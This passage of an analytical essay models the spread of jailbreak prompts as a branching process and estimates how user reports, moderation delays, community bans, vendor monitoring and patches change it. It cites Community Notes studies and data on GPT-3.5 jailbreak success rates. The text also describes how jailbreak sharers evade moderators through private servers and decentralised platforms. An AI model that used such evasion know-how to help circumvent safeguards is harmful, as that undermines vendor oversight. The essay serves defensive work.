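Gomez and colleagues checked the branching framework against two public collections of Twitter threads, one with 1,490 trees and the other with 818. Both collections label threads as false rumours, true rumours or non-rumours. For each category, the team compared generation totals, as Gleeson's team had done. In the early generations, the totals changed by a roughly constant factor from one generation to the next, as a branching process predicts.

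That supports the use of branching processes, but it is no evidence that anyone stopped a sharer, because both models predict a constant factor. A passive audience with k = 5 and p = 0.132 also has m = 0.66. An analyst would need the full offspring distribution to tell the two models apart, because 49% of sharers produce no new sharers in this passive case, compared with 60% in the active one. Gleeson and colleagues did compare full offspring distributions, but not to look for active stoppers. Comparing the passive and active models therefore shows what stoppers could do, but the Twitter data do not show that they do it.

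### Cascade sizes in the two models

When m is below 1 in both models, we can compare their expected cascade sizes, which are 1/(1 − kp) for the passive model and (1 − p)/(1 − 2p + p^(k+1)) for the active one. The preprint tabulates both, but its table for k = 3 contains misprints, including two percentages repeated from the table for k = 2, so the figures below come from the formulas.

| k | p | Passive size | Active size | Reduction |
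|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.64 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.00 | 2.27 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 50 | 3.71 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.72 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 100 | 1.90 | 98% |

The largest percentage reductions occur just below the passive threshold, which is p = 0.5 for k = 2 and p = 0.333 for k = 3, even though stoppers reduce m by a smaller percentage there than at lower p. With k = 2 and p = 0.1, stoppers reduce m from 0.20 to 0.11, which removes 45% of new sharers. At p = 0.49, they reduce it from 0.98 to 0.73, which removes 26%.

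The reductions are large because the passive cascade size grows without limit as kp approaches 1, while the active one stays close to 4 for k = 2 and close to 1.9 for k = 3. Any measure that lowered m from 0.98 to 0.73 would shrink the average cascade by the same 93%.

A few huge chains also dominate averages this close to the threshold. At k = 2 and p = 0.49, more than half of chains in the passive model have four sharers or fewer. In the active model, just over half consist of the first sharer alone. Stoppers therefore reduce the size of the typical chain modestly, but greatly reduce the rare chain that would have become big. This is still useful because the big chains do most of the harm.

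### When only some aware users act

The active model treats everyone who doesn't share as a stopper, which greatly overestimates the number of stoppers for jailbreak prompts. Somebody who scrolls past a prompt may not have recognised it as harmful, and many who do recognise it will not report it. The model is easy to extend to this case, but the extension below is not from the paper by Gomez and colleagues.

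Divide exposed users into three groups. A share p pass the prompt on, a share s are active stoppers, and the rest do nothing. The first person in the audience always sees the prompt. The second sees it unless the first was a stopper, which has probability 1 − s. The third sees it if neither of the first two was a stopper, which has probability (1 − s)², and so on. Everyone who sees the prompt passes it on with probability p, so

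m = p[1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)^(k−1)] = p(1 − (1 − s)^k)/s.

If everyone who declines is a stopper, s equals 1 − p and this formula becomes the one for the active model. As s approaches zero, the formula approaches pk.

The value of m is always below p/s, because even an unlimited audience would produce an average of only p/s new sharers before the first stopper appeared. Extinction is therefore certain if active stoppers are at least as common as sharers, regardless of the audience's size or how many people do nothing.

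Suppose, for example, that each sharer can reach 200 people and that 2% of those who see the prompt pass it on. Both numbers are invented.

| Active stoppers (s) | m | New sharers removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 3.63 | 9% |
| 1% | 1.73 | 57% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 75% |

One stopper per thousand people has little effect. With one per fifty, m is 0.98, just below 1, even though 96% of exposed users neither share nor report. Chains still average 57 sharers at that level. Doubling the stoppers to 4% would lower m to 0.50 and the average to two sharers.

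Persuasion could also get m down to 1 if it turned three-quarters of the sharers into passive refusers. That is 1.5% of exposed users, slightly fewer than the 2% who would need to be stoppers. But persuasion has to work on people who want to share the prompt, whereas stoppers can come from the 98% who were never going to share it.

The result depends mostly on sk, the number of stoppers in an average audience. In the table, sk is 0.2, 2 and 4. In a private group where each sharer reaches only 10 people but 40% of them pass the prompt on, m is again 4 without stoppers. A 2% share of stoppers would reduce it only to 3.66, because most audiences of 10 would contain no stopper. To reduce m to 1, stoppers would have to make up almost 40% of the group, or about two-thirds of everyone who doesn't share. People who report prompts are also unlikely to be found in a group this keen to share them. Two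 communities with the same m can therefore need very different numbers of stoppers, so an analyst has to know p and k separately.

Stoppers are more effective when reach is uneven. Suppose that 90% of sharers reach 20 people and 10% reach 1,820, so that the average is still 200. With p at 2% and no stoppers, m is still 4. Adding 0.1% stoppers reduces m to 2.03, compared with 3.63 when everyone's reach is the same. With 1% stoppers, m is 0.53 rather than 1.73. In the passive model, the accounts with the largest audiences contribute most of the new sharers, but their audiences are also the most likely to contain a stopper. Gomez and colleagues also allow for uneven reach, including a Zipf distribution, in which most people reach one or two others and a few reach a great many. Their condition for survival implies that the limit of p/(1 − p) applies to any distribution of reach.

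So far, s has counted only people whose reports succeed. Suppose instead that s is the share of exposed users who file a report, and let q be the fraction of reports that actually stop the sharer. (In the earlier sections q was the extinction probability.) If each report succeeds or fails independently of the others, we can replace s by sq:

m = p(1 − (1 − sq)^k)/(sq).

Extinction is now certain if sq is at least p. In the 200-person example, if 2% of exposed users report the prompt but only a quarter of reports succeed, m is 2.53, compared with 0.98 when every report succeeds. To guarantee extinction at that lower success rate, 8% of exposed users would have to report the prompt, four times the share who pass it on.

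The formula also assumes that a successful report takes effect before the next person sees the prompt, and that stoppers are spread evenly across audiences. Delays and clustering would both make m higher than the formula gives.

### Other ways of stopping a sharer

The more people a sharer reaches, the more chances there are for an audience report to stop them. Some other ways of stopping sharers lack this advantage.

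Quintanilha (2025), in *Transmissão de Rumores em Redes*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by one of Gomez's co-authors, models checks from outside the audience. A sharer contacts people at an average rate λ, and an inspector checks the sharer at random times, at an average rate θ. Each check blocks the sharer with probability q. On average, the sharer makes λ/(θq) contacts before being blocked, and a fraction p of those people become sharers, so

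m = λp/(θq).

This has the same form as the limit p/(sq), with s replaced by θ/λ, the number of checks per contact. If we assume that there is one check for every 100 contacts, that half of the checks lead to a block, and that p is 2%, then m is 4.

If a sharer posts twice as often and the inspector keeps the same schedule, m doubles. But in the partial-stopper model, m stays the same, because posting faster only brings the first stopper sooner. A platform that relies on spot checks therefore has to increase them in proportion to posting.

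Quintanilha also considers an inspector who blocks a sharer only after a fixed number of checks, w. The reproduction number m is then wλp/θ, so it is three times as high under a three-strikes rule as under a ban at the first check.

Sharers may also stop on their own. *Critical thresholds in stochastic rumors on trees* (Puerres, Junior and Rodriguez, 2025) studies a model in which people lose interest in spreading a rumour as soon as they contact somebody who already knows it. That person may be their own source or someone they have already told. Nobody reports anything, and people who choose not to spread the rumour keep quiet. The table compares the lowest p at which a chain can survive in this model with the thresholds in the two models of Gomez and colleagues, where k is the number of contacts a sharer has apart from their source.

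| k | Passive refusers only | Sharers stop at old news | All aware users stop the sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With only three contacts, a sharer soon meets somebody who has heard the rumour, and chains die more easily than they do with active stoppers. With 200 contacts, meeting such a person takes much longer. For large k, the threshold in the middle column is close to √(2/(πk)), so it falls towards zero as reach grows, although more slowly than 1/k. Loss of interest could matter on a crowded jailbreak forum where everyone has seen the famous prompts, but unlike active stopping, it does not set a threshold that holds for audiences of any size.

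In the active model, extinction is certain at any reach once half of exposed users are aware. Rovira (2026), in *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about people who act against false news. In that model, each person has N contacts per time step. Someone who hears the story from a spreader becomes a spreader with probability p. Otherwise they become a checker, who verifies that the story is false and tells any spreader they meet, and that spreader then stops. Rovira finds that the story can take off if pN is above 1 and concludes that "the more contacts there are, the more checkers are needed".

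The models differ in when a person who recognises the story as false can first stop a spreader. In the active model, that person immediately stops whoever told them the story. In Rovira's model, that person becomes a checker, who does not stop the spreader who told them the story and can only stop spreaders in later chance meetings. Early on, such meetings are rare because checkers are a tiny part of the population. If one person in a thousand is a checker and everyone has 10 contacts per time step, a spreader has about a 1% chance of meeting a checker in that step. At this stage checkers are little different from passive refusers, so the threshold of pN = 1 is equivalent to the passive threshold.

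That threshold is probably too optimistic even for Rovira's own model. It is based on pN, the number of new spreaders that one spreader creates in a single time step, but most spreaders stay active for longer than that while nearly everyone they meet is new to the story. The true reproduction number is therefore higher than pN, and a story could grow even when pN is below 1.

Checkers have more effect later in the spread. Rovira simulated a population of 10,000 with four initial spreaders, averaged 100 runs for each setting, and recorded the share of people who, by the end, had not heard the story or did not believe it. The number of contacts affected how long the spread lasted but made little difference to that share. Once a story is common, checkers are common too, so extra contacts bring a spreader more meetings with checkers as well as with new listeners.

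Users who report a jailbreak post fit the active model if their reports take effect before the rest of the audience sees it. Those who instead argue against jailbreaks whenever the subject comes up are more like Rovira's checkers, and do little more than passive refusers to stop a prompt that has just started to spread.

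## Checking whether real reports stop sharers as the model assumes

The active model of Gomez and colleagues assumes that people see a post one at a time, that reports always take effect immediately, that stoppers are spread evenly and that a stopped sharer never returns. None of these assumptions holds exactly on real platforms, and each departure from them raises m.

### Posts that stay up after a report

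A forum post collects readers over hours or days, so "one at a time" describes it fairly well. It fits a busy Discord channel less well, because everyone who is online sees a new message at about the same moment. Suppose that people see the prompt in batches of b, and that a stopper can protect only the batches after their own. Then

m = pb(1 − (1 − s)^k)/(1 − (1 − s)^b).

In the earlier invented example, a sharer can reach 200 people, 2% of those who see the prompt pass it on, and another 2% are stoppers. When people saw the prompt one at a time, m was 0.98. If they see it in batches of 50, m rises to 1.55. If all 200 see it at once, m is 4, the same as with no stoppers.

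Reports also take time to work, because somebody has to read them. Let d be the number of extra people who see the post between the first report and the removal. The first d + 1 people in the audience then see it whatever happens. Each later person sees it unless there was a stopper more than d places ahead of them. Adding up these probabilities gives

m = p(d + (1 − (1 − s)^(k − d))/s).

Here is the same example with different delays:

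| Extra viewers before removal (d) | m if 2% report | m if 10% report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 1.47 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 2.20 |

Since m is always larger than pd, no number of reporters can bring m down to 1 once pd reaches 1. When p is 2%, pd reaches 1 at 50 extra viewers. In groups that are keener to share, fewer extra viewers are enough to keep m above 1. If 40% of a 10-person audience pass the prompt on, a single extra viewer does so even when everybody else reports it.

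If moderators remove a post after half of a large audience has seen it, the post still produces at least half of the new sharers it otherwise would. To get a prompt with m = 4 below the threshold, they would have to remove each post before a quarter of its audience has seen it. For a prompt with m = 1.2, they could wait until 83% have seen it.

Suppose half of the audience arrives in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. Moderators would then have about two and a half hours at m = 4, six hours at m = 2 and more than 15 hours at m = 1.2. Some jailbreak posts probably collect readers much more slowly, because people find them through search months later, and that gives moderators more time.

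### How many reports succeed, and how soon

In *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, ailewu, a member of Reddit's policy team, writes that users created 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025. According to Android Authority, Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, user reports and Automod, a filter that looks for particular words and patterns, to moderate what users post. An analyst can't get s or d from totals like this, because they don't count the people who saw a post and did nothing.

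Reddit has also tested a tool called Rules Hub in more than 700 communities. It uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, and moderators can let it remove posts automatically. This could reduce d to nearly zero in an ordinary community, but moderators of a forum devoted to jailbreaks are unlikely to have a rule against them.

The best public evidence on how quickly users can act against a post comes from Community Notes on X. Volunteers propose a note on a misleading post, other volunteers rate it, and X displays the note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

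Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a group of posts that never got a note, weighted so that their views, likes and reposts had grown in the same way before the note appeared. Reposts were 46.1% lower than in the comparison group after the note appeared, but only 11.6% lower over the post's whole life.

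Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method and 20 months of data on 237,677 posts. They matched each post that had a displayed note with a similar post that had none, and compared how reposting changed. They estimated that notes reduced reposting by 62.0% after they were displayed and by 15.3% overall.

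Dividing the overall reduction in reposts by the reduction after the note appeared gives about 25% in both studies. So roughly a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared, and deleting the post at that moment would have prevented only those. If moderators removed every copy of a jailbreak prompt equally late, m would fall by 25%. That would bring m below 1 only for prompts whose m started below 1.33.

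The notes usually appeared after much of the reposting had happened. Chuai's team found a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its displayed note, while posts with notes took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. They estimated that notes displayed two hours after posting would have reduced total reposts by 53.1%. Slaughter and colleagues also found that faster notes reduced reposts more. The fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within 12 hours, reduced total reposts by 24.9%, and the slowest quarter, which took 47 hours or more, reduced them by 0.1%.

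*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) breaks down the delay for about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median time to write the first note was 10.4 hours, and rating it took another 7.2 hours. Only the rating time corresponds to d. The formula already accounts for the wait for the first volunteer, because when s is small, many people see a post before the first stopper does.

In Slaughter and colleagues' data, 83% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 91%. This is a problem for the earlier calculation with unreliable reports, which assumed that each report had an independent chance of success. In practice, a moderator who rejects one report of a post will probably reject the next one too.

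With 2% of exposed users reporting and a quarter of reports succeeding, that calculation gave an m of 2.53. Suppose instead that moderators remove a quarter of posts at the first report and never remove the others. Then

m = (0.75 × 4) + (0.25 × 0.98) = 3.25.

Extra reporters can't bring this below 3, because three-quarters of posts stay up no matter how many people report them. An analyst who knows only the overall success rate of reports could therefore be far too optimistic. The share of reported posts that eventually come down is more useful.

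### What evidence about false news can't tell us

Many people who share a false story believe it, so a correction gives them a reason to stop. But people who share a jailbreak prompt usually know what it does. If a label said that the prompt gets around a chatbot's safety rules, readers of a jailbreak forum would take it as a sign that they had found what they wanted.

People who write false posts also respond to notes. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the cut-off for display, and found that displaying the note roughly doubled the odds that the user deleted the post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) attributes such deletions to concern for reputation. On a jailbreak forum, a working prompt improves a person's reputation, so a public complaint is unlikely to have the same effect. It could even draw attention to the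 prompt. On X, posts that got a note after 47 hours or more then gained 13.6% more views than comparison posts, although their reposts did not increase.

Notes also seem to have less effect on people who get a post directly from its author. Slaughter and colleagues inferred this because posts with notes had shallower repost trees than comparison posts that had grown by the same amount, but not narrower ones. They suggest that people close to an author may share the author's outlook or feel more loyal. If so, notes would be least effective in audiences like those of jailbreak forums.

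A repost on X displays the original post, so one note reaches everyone who sees a repost. A jailbreak prompt copied into a new message is a separate post that needs its own report. The effect sizes from Community Notes are therefore a poor guide to the effect of jailbreak reports, and probably overstate it. The delays are somewhat more informative, but they may be too long, because a note needs agreement among many raters, whereas a moderator can delete a post after a single report.

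### Chasing copies through a network

If every copy needs its own report, moderators have to chase the prompt from post to post. *It Is Hard to Kill Fake News* (van der Hofstad and Shneer, 2023) works out when such a chase succeeds. In its model, a false story starts with one person and spreads along the links of a random network, taking a random time to cross each link. A correction starts from the same person and spreads in the same way. Anyone who receives the correction believes it, drops the story and passes the correction on. The authors call these assumptions optimistic.

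Let ν be the average number of further contacts of somebody reached through a link, and let c be the speed of the correction divided by the speed of the story. If the crossing times are independent and follow exponential distributions, their general condition reduces to a short one. A correction that is faster than the story keeps it to a limited number of people only if

4c/(1 + c)² ≤ 1/ν.

With ν = 10, the correction has to travel about 38 times as fast as the story. If it is slower, the story has some chance of reaching arbitrarily many people in a large enough network. The story crosses some links quickly by luck, and with ten new links at every step, there are so many routes that it stays ahead of the correction on a few.

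Even a correction that is only slightly faster than the story prevents the story from reaching a fixed share of the whole network. The proof suggests that if the correction is twice as fast, the number of people who hear the story before the correction grows no faster than about the square root of the network's size. In a network of a million people, that would be on the order of a thousand.

This protection can disappear when some people have so many more contacts than others that the variance in the number of contacts is infinite. The story can then have some chance of reaching a fixed share of the network, however fast the correction is. It may get to the largest hubs before the correction does, and from there it reaches a large part of the network almost at once.

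In the partial-stopper model, by contrast, uneven reach made stoppers more effective. Those stoppers act directly on the hub's post, whereas here the correction has to travel to the hub, which may pass the story on before the correction arrives.

Nobody passes on a correction to a jailbreak prompt, so moderators would have to do all of the chasing themselves, and the model overestimates how well they would do. But a platform that can search for a prompt's text doesn't have to follow links. It can remove every copy it finds at once, including those in channels where nobody would have complained. The chase model better describes what happens between platforms, where no single moderator can remove everything.

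### Audiences without stoppers

Stoppers lower m less when they are spread unevenly across audiences. In the 200-person example, m is 1.73 if 1% of every audience are stoppers. If half of the audiences have 2% and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but m is 2.49. If one audience in ten has 10% and the rest have none, m is 3.62. Extra stoppers in the same audience add little because the first to act ends the sharing.

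These averages assume that a new sharer is equally likely to end up with either kind of audience. In reality, members of a jailbreak group mostly share with each other, and they joined because they wanted the prompts, so they rarely have a reason to report one. To allow for this, an analyst can divide people into insiders, who belong to such groups, and outsiders, who don't, and estimate how many new sharers of each type one sharer produces. The numbers here are invented:

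| | New insider sharers | New outsider sharers |
|---|---|---|
| Each insider sharer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Each outsider sharer | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Start with one insider. The next generation has 1.5 insiders and 0.5 outsiders on average, or 2 sharers in total. Those insiders produce 2.25 insiders and 0.75 outsiders, and the outsiders add 0.05 and 0.1, which makes 3.15 sharers. The generation after that has 4.86. The ratio between generations soon settles at 1.54, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. It is the larger solution λ of

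(1.5 − λ)(0.2 − λ) = 0.5 × 0.1.

This number takes the place of m. The chain can survive only if it is above 1.

If outsiders stop sharing altogether, the second row becomes zero and the growth factor falls only from 1.54 to 1.5. Persuading the whole general public never to repost a jailbreak prompt would therefore hardly slow the spread of this one. If outsiders keep sharing as before, the number of new insiders per insider has to fall from 1.5 to below 0.94 to bring the growth factor under 1.

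Outsiders can still help by reporting insiders' posts, but only if they see them. Shen and colleagues found that some Discord users tried to avoid detection by asking others not to post their prompts on public platforms. The prompts in that group took 142 days to reach Reddit.

In the invented example, secrecy hardly slows the prompt's spread. If insiders produce no outsider sharers, the growth factor is again 1.5, and the people most likely to report the prompt never see it. But the group eventually runs out of members. The six Discord servers in Shen's data had between 3 and 106 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts. A chain that started with one insider and grew by 1.5 per generation would need more than 106 sharers in total by the ninth generation. A prompt can therefore keep circulating on a single server out of moderators' sight, but it can't spread widely unless members take it somewhere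 else.

### Sharers who come back

Removing a post doesn't prevent the sharer from posting the prompt again. Let u be the chance that a stopped sharer tries again with a new audience of the same size. In the 200-person example with 2% stoppers, m rises from 0.98 to 1.30 if u is a quarter and to 1.93 if u is a half. For very large audiences, m is close to

p/(s(1 − u)),

so extinction is certain, whatever the size of the audience, if s(1 − u) is at least p. When half of all stopped sharers come back, it takes twice as many stoppers to guarantee this. The calculation somewhat overstates the problem if a returning sharer reaches many of the same people, since they have already seen the prompt.

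*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares two groups of X users. The first group wrote 29,049 misleading posts that were displayed with a corrective note, and the second wrote 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The first group was not detectably less likely to post misleading content later.

Other evidence is slightly more encouraging. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that people tend to post less often overall after receiving a note. But they keep nearly all of their followers, so their next post can reach about as many people as the last.

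A note leaves the account open, while a moderator can suspend it. Suspension should lower u. The person can still open a new account, but would have to rebuild an audience. For most jailbreak sharers u may be low anyway, since most accounts in Shen's data shared only once. The people behind the few persistent accounts are the most likely to return.

### Removing the largest sharers

Since a few accounts can produce most of the new sharers, moderators could concentrate on those accounts. In the earlier example of uneven reach, 10% of sharers reach 1,820 people each, the rest reach 20, and m is 4 without stoppers. If a platform silences the top 10% before they post, m drops to 0.36. This works even in groups with no stoppers, because no one has to report anything.

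Part of the audience may follow a banned account to another platform. If half of it does, m in this example is 2.18. The ban brings m below 1 only if fewer than about 18% of the audience follow. If followers are twice as likely to share as the people who stay behind, that threshold drops to 9%. The second case is more realistic, since people who take the trouble to move are probably keener than average.

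Reddit's bans of whole communities give some idea of what happens. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in related communities on Voat, a rival site, in the 90 days before and after three bans:

| Banned Reddit community | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate (2015) | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 |
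| CringeAnarchy (2019) | 369 | 2,048 |

Activity on Voat clearly jumped, but these counts don't give the share of members who moved. Ahmed did not match accounts across the two sites, and for CringeAnarchy the increase began before the ban. Monti and colleagues, whose study Ahmed reviews, looked at migration directly and found that only part of each community, FatPeopleHate and GreatAwakening, moved. GreatAwakening's members were more likely to rebuild their old connections.

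Those who moved to Voat also had far fewer other users around them. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) compares six general-interest Reddit communities, on subjects such as gaming and funny pictures, with their Voat equivalents. The Reddit communities were about 158 times as active in total. A prompt whose sharers moved to a site like Voat would therefore have far fewer outsiders to reach.

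Ahmed's review cites evidence for and against bans. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that after the 2015 bans many users left Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities that moved to their own websites, where participation fell but some of the content became more extreme. For jailbreaks, the equivalent risk is a smaller group that shares more intensively and has no stoppers.

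Reddit has apparently tried this on its main jailbreak forum. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum had more than 229,000 members by then, about 17 times as many as in 2023. The ban notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site. PiunikaWeb also reported that members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can take them down.

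PiunikaWeb gives no figures for the move, so we don't know whether 1% or half of the members went to Discord. We couldn't reliably estimate the share from how much members talked about moving, either. Ahmed found that after the FatPeopleHate ban, the share of Voat posts about migration fell from 3.8% to 0.6% while total activity rose more than 250-fold.

The value of m can rise even when the audience shrinks. In an invented example, each sharer on the old forum could reach 200 people, of whom 4 would pass the prompt on and 2 were stoppers, so m was 1.73. After a ban, 50 of the 200 move to a private server, including 2 of the 4 who would share and neither of the stoppers. Each sharer there produces 2 new sharers, so m rises to 2. This growth can't last long on one server, because sharers soon run out of members who haven't seen the prompt.

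The ban also makes it harder for newcomers to find the group. Another study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, which Ahmed cites, examined a milder measure on Reddit called a quarantine, which leaves a community open but makes it less visible. The study found that quarantines greatly reduced the number of new members, while existing members behaved much as before. If jailbreak forums respond in the same way, a ban would help mostly by keeping new people from joining, and an analyst who measured m only among the remaining members would miss that benefit.

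## Modelling a vendor's patch and judging how well patches work

People who move their jailbreak prompts to a private server escape the forum's moderators, but most of them still run the prompts on a vendor's model, so a patch can affect them.

A patch makes every copy of a prompt fail at once on the vendor's model, whereas active stopping ends one person's sharing and leaves the prompt working for everyone else. The patch doesn't directly end anyone's sharing, so the chain shrinks only as people stop passing on a prompt that no longer works. Use therefore falls on the day of the patch, while sharing falls later and perhaps by less, so an analyst has to track the two separately.

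### How a patch changes the chain

A patch gives the chain one reproduction number before it arrives and a lower one afterwards, and the average size of each generation is the size of the one before multiplied by whichever number applies. Suppose m is 4 before the patch and 0.8 after it, and the patch arrives just as the fourth generation has posted. The average generation sizes are

1, 4, 16, 64, 256, then 205, 164, 131 and so on.

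The chain is now certain to die out, but slowly. The latest 256 sharers lead to another 1,024 on average, three times as many as the 341 who shared the prompt before the patch. If the patch lowers m to 0.28 instead, only about 100 more follow. The two values of m correspond to the 80% and 93% drops in reuse that Chen's team found for failed texts in the Tensor Trust game. These later sharers do much less harm than the same number would have done before the patch, because people who get the prompt from them find that it fails on the patched model.

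Sharing is also unlikely to die out by chance once many people are sharing a prompt. With Poisson sharing and m = 1.2, a chain that starts with one sharer has a 69% chance of dying out. With ten sharers, all ten chains have to die out, and the chance falls to 2%. With 256 sharers, it is practically zero. Patches usually arrive when a prompt is already popular, so they have to push m below 1 to end the sharing.

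Whether they do depends on how many people notice that the prompt has stopped working. Let B be the fraction of previously successful uses that the patch blocks, and let t be the fraction of would-be sharers who check that the prompt works before they pass it on. If those who see it fail drop it and everyone else carries on as before, the reproduction number after the patch is

m(1 − tB).

If a patch blocks 99% of uses and half of the would-be sharers check whether the prompt still works before sharing it, m falls from 4 to only 2.02. The number of sharers still roughly doubles with each generation, even though the patch has stopped almost all use. About 76% of would-be sharers would have to check to bring m below 1, compared with about 17% for a prompt that starts at m = 1.2.

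The Tensor Trust players didn't have to check, because the game showed them whether each attack had worked. The 80% and 93% drops are therefore probably close to the most that a patch could achieve by making a prompt fail. On a forum, a single comment saying that the prompt no longer works can inform everyone who reads the thread. But people who receive the prompt copied into a new message don't see those comments.

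### How far a prompt gets before the first report

A vendor has to learn about a prompt before it can patch it. Let r now be the probability that an exposed user reports the prompt to the vendor, rather than the daily growth rate it was in m = e^(rT). If users decide independently whether to report, the number exposed up to and including the first report follows a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls it takes to get a six with a die. The average is 1/r, so with an assumed r of 0.001, the first report takes 1,000 exposures on average.

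The number of exposures before a prompt's first report varies a lot. Half of all prompts would get their first report within 693 exposures and a tenth within about 105, but one in twenty would reach 3,000 people without a report.

All of this assumes that somebody reports the prompt before its chain dies out. Suppose that each sharer reaches 200 people and 0.4% of them pass the prompt on, so m = 0.8. About 59% of these chains die out before anyone reports them. For the rest, the first report comes after about 460 exposures on average, less than half of 1/r, because few chains survive long enough to produce a late report. Vendors therefore hear mostly about prompts that spread unusually far. This helps them catch the prompts that do the most harm, but it makes a collection of reported prompts a biased sample for estimating m.

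Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, proved a related result for a disease in a large, well-mixed population. The number of people still spreading the disease when it is first detected, which corresponds to the first report here, also follows a geometric distribution, provided that a detection happens at all. They compare the epidemic to a queue in which a single server divides its time equally among all the customers. Customers who arrive while the server is working on somebody count as that person's offspring, and a detection corresponds to a catastrophe that strikes the queue at a constant rate.

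The result holds however long people stay infectious, but only if the rates of contact and detection stay constant during that time. A forum post that gets most of its readers on the first day doesn't meet this condition. A geometric distribution has only one parameter, so analysts can't separate the rate of sharing from the rate of reporting, even with a long record of how many people were sharing each prompt at the first report.

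Vendors can look for jailbreaks in their own traffic instead of depending only on user reports. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this lets the company study jailbreaks and block them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of exposed users try a prompt and that monitoring catches 5% of those who do. Each exposed user then has about a 0.6% chance of alerting the vendor, through either monitoring or a report, and the first alert comes after an average of 167 exposures, compared with 1,000 with user reports alone.

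Monitoring can help a vendor detect a prompt even if nobody reports it. Moderators can't see when someone uses a prompt in private and never mentions it, but each attempt gives the vendor another chance to spot the prompt. This also works in closed groups whose members would never report a prompt.

### What the vendor's response time adds

Once a report arrives, the vendor has to read it, confirm it and build a fix. Meanwhile the prompt keeps spreading. If the number of people exposed doubles every D days and the patch takes W days, the average number exposed by the time it arrives is

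(1/r) × 2^(W/D).

With r = 0.001, a 14-day wait and a doubling time of three days, the prompt reaches about 25,000 people. Here are some variations, all with invented inputs:

| | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.001, 14-day wait | 25,400 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many people report | 12,700 | 1,000 |
| Half the wait | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| Vendor acts only on the fifth report | 127,000 | 10,000 |

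For the fast prompt, halving the wait W prevents 80% of the exposures, and doubling the reporting rate r prevents 50%. For the slow prompt, doubling the reporting rate prevents more. Doubling r always saves one doubling time, while halving the wait saves W/2 days, so halving the wait prevents more exposures whenever W is longer than two doubling times.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived the same kind of formula for disease surveillance. They simulated a branching process in which each infected person has some chance of being detected, and an alarm goes off after a set number of detections and a delay. The average number of cases at the alarm is close to

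(detections needed) × m^(delay in generations) / (chance of detecting each case).

Of the three quantities, only the delay is in the exponent. In a simulation of Wuhan in 2019, routine testing of hospital patients would have detected COVID-19 after about 2,300 cases instead of 3,400, which is a third fewer cases but only about three days earlier.

Liu and colleagues also used their model to predict when each US state would detect its first COVID-19 case, and the predictions were off by just under a week on average. For a prompt that doubles every three days, a one-week error changes the estimated number of exposures by a factor of about five. The figure of 25,000 is therefore only a rough guide, even if r and D are right.

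The formula overestimates exposures when the wait for a patch is long, because growth slows once most of the people who want the prompt have seen it. For a 48-day wait, it gives 16 doublings and 65 million exposures, far more than the number of people who have ever joined a jailbreak forum. In such a case, the patch probably arrives after the prompt has reached nearly everyone who was looking for it.

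Such a late patch can still prevent a lot of use if people keep returning to the prompt. In Shen's data, large groups of similar prompts lasted 208 days on average, so a patch after a month would have come early in their life. Small groups lasted 42 days on average, and many would have ended, or nearly ended, before a vendor had heard of them and produced a fix.

### How much a patch reduces success

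The clearest historical example is OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreak prompts on three versions from 2023 and measured the average attack success rate. They tested prompts from the 11 largest groups and a random sample of 129 others, and also asked the same forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt.

| Version | Largest groups | Other prompts | No jailbreak prompt |
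|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0.685 | 0.644 | 0.410 |
| June 13 | 0.671 | 0.614 | 0.413 |
| November 6 | 0.103 | 0.162 | 0.416 |

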